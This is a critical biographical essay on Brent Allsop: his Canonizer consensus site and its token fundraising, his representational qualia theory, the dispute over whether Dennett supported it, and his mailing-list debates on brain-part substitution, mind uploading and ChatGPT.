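On 21 December 2018 Allsop announced to the Extropian list that "now that we have a little Ether money, we've launched Canonizer 2.0". Ether is the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. He didn't say how much they had or where it came from. He introduced Jim Bennett as his partner and linked to a video Bennett had just made about the site. What else Bennett did for Canonizer is unclear.

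Allsop also asked for money. He called this "investing", in quotation marks, and explained that legally they had to call it donating until they held a "canonizer security token offering". A security token is a digital token that, like a share, investors buy in the hope of a return, so the laws on selling investments apply to it. It is not known whether the offering took place. The company still existed in 2025, when the University of Arizona's *TSC 2025 Presenter Index* (2025), a list of speakers at a consciousness conference, gave Allsop's affiliation as Canonizer.com LLC in Salt Lake City.

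The relaunch doesn't seem to have drawn many new participants to the consciousness survey. It had about 50 participants in 2013 and 69 in 2023, a gain of roughly two people a year. If the earlier figure excluded non-experts, growth was even slower.

One reason may be that the site is hard to understand. An early version of the LessWrong Wiki page *Debate tools* listed "the whole canonization thing" as Canonizer's advantage and "it's kinda complicated" as its drawback. In *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, the blogger at Astral Codex Ten recalls seeing a dozen similar projects fail and argues that real debates almost never break down into premises and conclusions that software can map. Canonizer avoids that difficulty because it records positions and doesn't require anyone to dissect an argument, but it still needs people to participate.

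William Flynn Wallace, a social psychologist on the list, replied to the announcement that he had looked at the site and couldn't tell what it was for. He asked who the respondents were and what qualified them. He warned that the wording of a question can swing answers wildly, and said that designing surveys takes experts. When Allsop mentioned global warming as a future topic, Wallace asked whether he meant national polls or surveys of the intelligentsia, and who would check the data. He expected answers about global warming to change from year to year much more than answers about consciousness.

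Allsop replied that Canonizer wasn't a traditional survey, because those are about what people disagree on and he wanted to find and build agreement. He admitted that "we are completely failing at communicating" how the site works, then explained the camps and compared the vetting to Wikipedia's, which the crowd does. Wallace (2018), in *Canonizer 2.0*, found this "much clearer". Wallace now saw the site as a forum that neither produces data nor checks it. He thought it a very good idea and said he would probably get involved, but he told Allsop, who was planning to sell tokens, that this was "not the same thing as saying that it has any market value".

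Wallace could have criticized Allsop more strongly. Allsop had partly addressed the concern about wording, since participants who dislike a statement can write another one, unlike people filling in a questionnaire. But a camp's supporters write its statement and want signatures, so they have a reason to prefer wording that is easy to sign.

His answer about vetting doesn't address who takes part, since a crowd can improve a text but can't correct for the absence of people who never joined. Allsop acknowledged this in his PhilPapers post, writing that any survey is "only as good and comprehensive as the people who have participated". In 2023 he encouraged anyone who disagreed with the emerging consensus to "fix it", or to start a competing camp if the current supporters objected.

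Allsop told Wallace that the philosopher David Chalmers had once raised the same concerns. According to Allsop, Chalmers heard about the Canonizer survey, "stole my idea" and carried it out in the traditional way, as the PhilPapers survey of philosophers' opinions. Allsop gave no evidence for this. The dates allow it, because the PhilPapers survey first ran in 2009, but Chalmers would hardly have needed Canonizer to think of polling a profession about its opinions. Canonizer's original features are its negotiated statements and shared camps, which the PhilPapers survey lacks.

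Allsop called the PhilPapers survey a disaster because it reinforced the belief, which he thought false, that there is no consensus in the field. But his evidence of consensus came from Canonizer, where some is almost bound to appear because participants look for wording they can all sign. A survey that asks a defined group the same questions can at least reveal disagreement among its members.

### The score as an argument

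Omar Rahman had objected to the way Allsop used the numbers. He thought Canonizer could be "a wonderful thing" as a map for finding ideas, but complained that Allsop only used it "as a club to bludgeon others into agreeing". He called this an appeal to authority, and thought it was worse because Allsop's list included Dennett, a leading critic of qualia.

Allsop was partly answering a question of fact. He thought another subscriber, Bryan, was assuming that most people believe in a non-physical soul, and a count of experts' beliefs has some bearing on that. But he went on to cite a nearly unanimous "expert consensus" that colour qualities belong to something in the brain. Rahman's complaint about that is fair, because the consensus was not well measured and Allsop had recruited many of the experts himself. Rahman went too far, though, in calling every appeal to authority an error, since people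 who can't judge a question themselves often do well to follow a well-measured consensus.

In the 2023 article Allsop described the camps as "kind of like a dynamic petition". He hoped that enough support would eventually persuade experimenters to look for whatever in the brain has the quality of redness. "Petition" describes the site better than "survey" does, because the people who sign a petition need not be typical of everyone else. A neuroscientist could ignore the percentage and consider whether the proposed experiment was worth doing.

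## Whom has he worked and argued with, and what does he do now?

Allsop counts Daniel Dennett, one of the best-known critics of qualia, among the supporters of representational qualia theory. The claim dates from the open letter of July 2012. Two camps on Canonizer were then arguing over a line in *Consciousness Explained* that Allsop had attacked since 1997, in which Dennett says it only seems to us that we have qualia. The property dualists were preparing a new statement that called this a mistake. Supporters of Representational Functionalism replied that Dennett couldn't mean people have no experiences, because anyone who seems to have an experience is having one. They thought he meant that experiences only seem to have magical properties beyond physics.

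In *Currently leading "qualia" camp attacking Dennett's "mistake"*, Allsop asked Dennett and Keith Frankish what they thought of this defence. He wanted an answer before either camp settled its wording, so nobody would have to guess what Dennett meant.

### Did Dennett agree?

Dennett responded, but Allsop wrote on the PhilPapers forum that Dennett "hasn't yet addressed the issue raised in the letter". The post doesn't mention a reply from Frankish. Allsop wrote that the response had still led to a new camp, "Dennett's Predictive Bayesian Coding Theory", beneath Representational Functionalism. He also added Dennett to the functionalists who, by his account, accepted the main doctrines of representational qualia theory. He reasoned that Dennett "admits there is something there" and just thinks it best to ignore it.

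The new camp's statement reads as if Dennett's admirers wrote it. In the version Rahman copied in April 2013, the writers say they believe Dennett is asserting that the brain produces consciousness by something like Bayesian inference, updating expectations in the light of evidence. They add that nothing phenomenal is necessary to form consciousness. Representational qualia theory says the opposite, so it's odd to find this camp beneath it. Rahman pointed out that the statement doesn't support the existence of qualia.

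Dennett's own slides from that summer are clearer. The camp statement quotes a sentence from Dennett (2012), *A Phenomenal Confusion about Access and Consciousness*, a talk he gave in Montreal two weeks before the letter, so the statement almost certainly draws on that talk. His main example was an after-image. Someone who stares at a flag in complementary colours and then looks away sees a red stripe. The stripe isn't in front of the viewer, and nothing in the brain is a red stripe either. Dennett argued that there is no red stripe and that it only seems to the viewer that there is one. He compared it to the Fountain of Youth, which Ponce de León could search for although it didn't exist.

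Dennett attributed the apparent red stripe to the brain's constant prediction of its own inputs. When nothing contradicts the prediction of a red stripe, the viewer can think and talk about the stripe as if it were real. He imagined giving a robot the same kind of colour vision, so that it too reported the stripe, and challenged his audience to say what the robot lacked.

Dennett told the same audience that nobody will find sweetness by examining glucose, and that it should be studied in the brain and its evolution. Allsop says much the same about redness and strawberries. But Allsop looks for something in the brain that has the quality, and Dennett thought that nothing there has it.

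Dennett doesn't seem to have changed his mind later. In *Why and How Does Consciousness Seem the Way it Seems?*, he presented the Bayesian approach as something his old theory had anticipated, whereas Allsop had called that theory "now primitive". In *'Magic, Illusions, and Zombies'* (2018), Dennett answered the philosopher Galen Strawson, who had accused him of denying consciousness. In the central passage, quoted in the forum thread *What is Dennett's point against Strawson?*, Dennett wrote that consciousness seems to many people to involve direct acquaintance with qualia, and he called this "a philosopher's illusion".

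The 2023 paper cites the camp's position on Canonizer and a personal communication as evidence of Dennett's agreement. Allsop may well have had a friendly message from Dennett accepting the arrangement, perhaps with "qualia" in the light sense. But in the same paper Allsop says all the theory's supporters define consciousness as "Computationally bound elemental intrinsic qualities like redness and greenness", which contradicts Dennett's published work. Dennett died in 2024, and there is no good reason to count him as a supporter without seeing the message.

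### Replacing the brain piece by piece

Functionalists have made the same argument to Allsop for years. Stathis Papaioannou, a subscriber to the Extropian list, raised it in a December 2016 message, which Allsop quoted in his reply, *Do digital computers feel?* (2016). Papaioannou credited the argument to Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995).

Papaioannou (2017), in *Do digital computers feel?*, started from the premise that the brain consists of parts that interact with their neighbours. If a surgeon replaced one part with another that interacted with its neighbours in the same way, the whole brain would behave as before. If the original part was essential for qualia, the person's qualia would change, but nothing they did or said would. Papaioannou asked Allsop to consider that this person would wrongly insist that strawberries looked as red as ever.

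Allsop's usual example is an imaginary world with three colours, where three chemicals that carry signals between neurons each have a colour quality. Glutamate has redness, glycine has greenness and aspartate has whiteness. Papaioannou explained that in a real brain, one neuron releases glutamate, which fits a receptor on the next neuron. The receptor changes shape and lets charged atoms through, which changes the voltage and can make the neuron fire. Glycine won't work in a glutamate receptor, but if someone also swaps the receptor for a glycine receptor that opens similar channels, the neuron will fire exactly when it did before. He challenged Allsop to find the step in this chain where the swap could make the person report a difference.

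In *Theoretical Breakthrough?* (2017), Allsop called the argument a "functional fallacy". In his imagined world, a "binding neuron" receives redness and greenness together and fires only if they differ. After the swap both inputs are glycine, so the neuron should stop firing. In Papaioannou's version it continues to fire, and Allsop concluded that the swap had destroyed the function that mattered, the ability to compare qualities. He had already complained in *Do digital computers feel?* (2017) that "only observable behaviour" was a "completely qualia blind" standard.

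The reply has some force. If the binding neuron responds to redness itself, the glycine parts don't interact with it as the glutamate parts did, and Papaioannou hasn't made a fair swap. But he can then ask for a replacement that affects the binding neuron exactly as redness would. Allsop then has to say either that no such part is possible or that the person would lose the experience without noticing.

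In a 2025 thread, Allsop suggested that redness might belong to some quantum state, so that the subject would report redness only if that very state were present and any substitution would fail. A test could refute that claim. But in the same message he wrote that a successful substitution would only prove that the new system had no qualia, which means neither result could count against his view.

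Some philosophers also reject Papaioannou's conclusion. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Mogensen called a version of the argument perhaps the strongest case that a conscious system needn't be made of any particular material, and set out a way to resist it. The binding neuron is Allsop's own way of defending his position.

Another subscriber, Ben Zaiboc, probably understood the dispute best. He realised that Allsop thought it mattered what happened inside each part, while everyone else cared only about how the parts interacted. Zaiboc still considered Allsop "profoundly incorrect", but wrote that he finally understood him.

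Allsop copied his reply to a man he called only James. He said that James had put the substitution argument to him "what seems to be hundreds of times" over many years, in ever better versions. He also credited James's prodding for leading him to an idea that became central to his theory, that the difference a person experiences between redness and greenness must appear to an outside observer as a difference between two physical things.

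### "Physicists Don't Understand Color"

In 2021 Allsop asked the Mormon Transhumanist Association's mailing list for comments on a video promoting the theory (Allsop 2021, *Newest version of our video on conscoiusenss*). Lincoln Cannon suggested a simpler title, "Consciousness: not a hard problem, just a color problem". The "hard problem" is Chalmers's name for the question of why brain activity comes with experience. Allsop liked the title but worried that opponents of qualia would call them idiots, since science already knows what colour of light things reflect. He said it was strictly a "colorness" problem. The 2023 paper ends with Cannon's line almost word for word.

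The paper sets out the current form of the theory. It keeps Allsop's distinction between red and redness, and ties "red" to light of about 650 nanometres. He thinks physicists understand only red, and he calls any language with a single word for both "qualia blind".

Allsop thinks brain scanning has the same fault. In his 2015 talk to the association, he described research by Jack Gallant, who used brain scans to reconstruct the films his subjects were watching. Allsop had asked how Gallant got the colours, and recalled the answer as "we just false-colored it", using the colours of the original film.

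Suppose two volunteers in the three-colour world look at a strawberry. The first one's knowledge of it is made of glutamate and the second one's is made of glycine. If a researcher matches each scan to the strawberry, both pictures come out red, hiding the difference. If the researcher uses a single key for both brains, with glutamate always shown as red, the second picture comes out green. Allsop's criticism of what such scans can show about experience is reasonable, though Gallant's purpose was to reconstruct films. The single key would reveal a chemical difference between the volunteers, but it would reveal a difference in experience only if glutamate feels the same to everyone.

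Allsop says in the paper that the glutamate hypothesis is probably too simple, because red has so many shades. He uses it because it would be easy to refute, by finding someone who experienced redness without glutamate. Taken literally, the hypothesis fails anyway, because glutamate is the brain's most common excitatory transmitter and carries signals that have nothing to do with colour. In 2025 he called it only one of many candidates and said that others had far more support on Canonizer.

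The acknowledgements thank the reviewers and one named person, Karl Kjer, who commented on drafts. Steven Lehar, who writes about visual perception, seems to have influenced Allsop the longest. In 2017 Allsop copied him into the argument with Papaioannou and called him the first person to help him understand how knowledge in the brain could work, "back in the 80s", so Allsop's interest began years before his earliest known posts. In 2013 Allsop had listed Lehar among the experts taking part in the Canonizer survey, along with Chalmers, Stuart Hameroff and John Smythies. There is no sign that Lehar or Smythies worked on the paper.

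### Is redness in the brain?

The paper's main argument uses Allsop's old red-green swap. The swap happens between the retina and the optic nerve, so the light reaching the eye is still red. He concludes that redness is a property of the viewer's knowledge, not of the strawberry or the light, and therefore that something in the brain has redness and that this redness makes it behave as it does.

The first half of this is convincing. The second half assumes that if the strawberry doesn't have the redness, something else must.

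If a newspaper clerk mixes up "hot" and "cold" when copying out temperatures, a hot day will appear in the paper as cold. The error is in the copying, not the weather, but it doesn't make the newspaper itself cold. A functionalist can say the same about the strawberry. After the swap, the brain is in the state that green things normally cause, with all the usual effects on memory, attention and speech. The strawberry therefore looks green, and nothing in the brain has to be green.

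Allsop answers that a newspaper needs a reader and that the word "cold" means nothing without a dictionary, whereas people apprehend redness directly. This is the best part of his case, since it would be absurd to put another reader inside the head to interpret the brain's symbols. But a functionalist doesn't need one. A thermostat's switch stands for "too cold" because of what trips it and what it turns on, without anyone reading it. Brain states could get their meaning in a similar but far more complicated way. Allsop would say that this leaves out what redness is like, which is the point in dispute.

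Functionalists on the Extropian list have also asked what glutamate could have besides its behaviour. Santostasi (2023), in *Symbol Grounding*, endorsed the argument that physics describes only how things behave, never what they are, so only behaviour distinguishes glutamate from glycine. He said he had tried to explain this to Allsop many times. Allsop could accept the premise about physics but reject the conclusion, because redness could be part of what physics doesn't describe. Philosophers call this kind of view Russellian monism, and Allsop has classified the glutamate hypothesis as a form of it. The position is respectable, but it makes redness hard to find by experiment, because chemists can already explain how glutamate behaves without mentioning it.

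### Three grades of effing

In the 2015 talk and the 2023 paper, Allsop ranks the ways of conveying what an experience is like. The weak form uses a dictionary, so that once scientists know which brain process is redness, they can look for it in other people, and someone could truthfully say, "My redness is like your greenness". Like the quale reader in his 2010 paper, this method works only if the same process has the same quality in everyone.

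The stronger form is for qualities a person has never experienced. Researchers would find one, give it a name such as "grue", connect it to the person's consciousness and switch it on. For the strongest form, Allsop wants a "neural ponytail", an idea he takes from the film *Avatar*. It would join two brains as the corpus callosum joins the two halves of one brain, and each person would experience both sets of qualities together. He says such awareness "cannot be mistaken". The neural ponytail is a version of the joined brains he proposed in 1997.

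Jason Resch, a functionalist in a discussion group called The Important Questions, gave good reasons in July 2025 to doubt this. He thought that if someone who loves chocolate joined brains with someone who hates it, the taste would be one person's experience, the other's, or something new, and in each case one of them would fail to learn what it had been like for the other. He also pointed out that monkeys given a new colour receptor by gene therapy took weeks to start telling the new colours apart, so the receiving brain may have to change before it can use what it gets.

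Allsop (2025), in *Chat GPT easily gets qualities and can probably describes them better than*, answered that chocolate was a needlessly complicated example. He said a joined mind could be aware of the same redness twice, once bound to one person's bad memories and once to the other's good ones. Resch replied that the joined mind would also be the one remembering, so it couldn't be sure that either experience had been like that before. Even if Allsop is right about what he experiences now, his certainty doesn't extend to what someone else experienced before the operation.

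### Uploading and ChatGPT

Allsop discussed mind uploading in his most recent known talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, in April 2024. According to the association, he imagines people joining their subjective worlds through neural ponytails and then moving gradually into enhanced digital avatars without a break in experience. He doesn't want to copy a mind and delete the original.

If Allsop's theory is right, uploading to the wrong material, which for him includes any ordinary digital computer, would be dangerous even if done gradually. The surgeon in Papaioannou's argument could also work gradually, and on Allsop's account the patient might lose all qualia and never notice.

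He applied the same reasoning to chatbots in July 2025, after telling ChatGPT that the hard problem comes down to finding which description of the brain describes redness. ChatGPT called this "profound and elegant" and listed some candidate descriptions. Allsop was pleased and posted the exchange. Papaioannou then asked why ChatGPT shouldn't have feelings attached to words, perhaps quite unlike human ones.

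Allsop replied that the only relevant physical properties of a language model are voltages in a processor, which are either on or off. He couldn't imagine a voltage having a quality, and no engineer had chosen qualities for the machine to use. Papaioannou said that neurons could be described as on or off too, and that both brains and chips are made of complicated materials. If glutamate might be redness, why couldn't some part of a chip have a quality? Allsop has no good answer to this, since other people are just as unable to imagine glutamate having a quality as he is to imagine a voltage having one.

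He fell back on the argument that binding, a person's awareness of redness and greenness together, requires more than cause and effect. Papaioannou didn't see the difficulty, since a self-driving car combines data from cameras, lidar and sonar without any special binding circuit. Allsop doesn't dispute that a machine can combine information, as the car does, but he denies that the car has a unified experience. He hasn't said what a brain does, beyond cause and effect, to produce one.

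Papaioannou also posted ChatGPT's criticism of Allsop's argument, including the objection that nothing could prove the theory false, and said he agreed with it. By then ChatGPT had produced arguments for both sides, so its support did little to strengthen either man's case.

In August, Gordon Swobe was more receptive to Allsop. Swobe said he had one foot in the property dualist camp and one in the physicalist camp. He thought he understood Allsop better than ever, and suggested that people grasp the same physical reality in two ways, through the senses and through the intellect. Allsop agreed. On 16 August he asked whether the group had "finally arrived at a scientific consensus" and proposed writing a short joint statement, much as he would on Canonizer. Within hours, Papaioannou asked how anyone could compare human redness with that of plasma beings inside stars.

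Allsop had recently broken his arm and been in and out of hospital, but he kept posting. He also joined a long thread, *Philosophy of Mind Assessment app* (Swobe, 2025), about an app that Swobe was building to tell people which theory of mind they hold. Resch suggested that the app ask users whether two functionally equivalent brains would experience the same qualia, and that a "yes" count towards functionalism. The group's index, *the important questions*, shows activity in the thread on 2 September 2025. There is no record of a later post or talk by Allsop.
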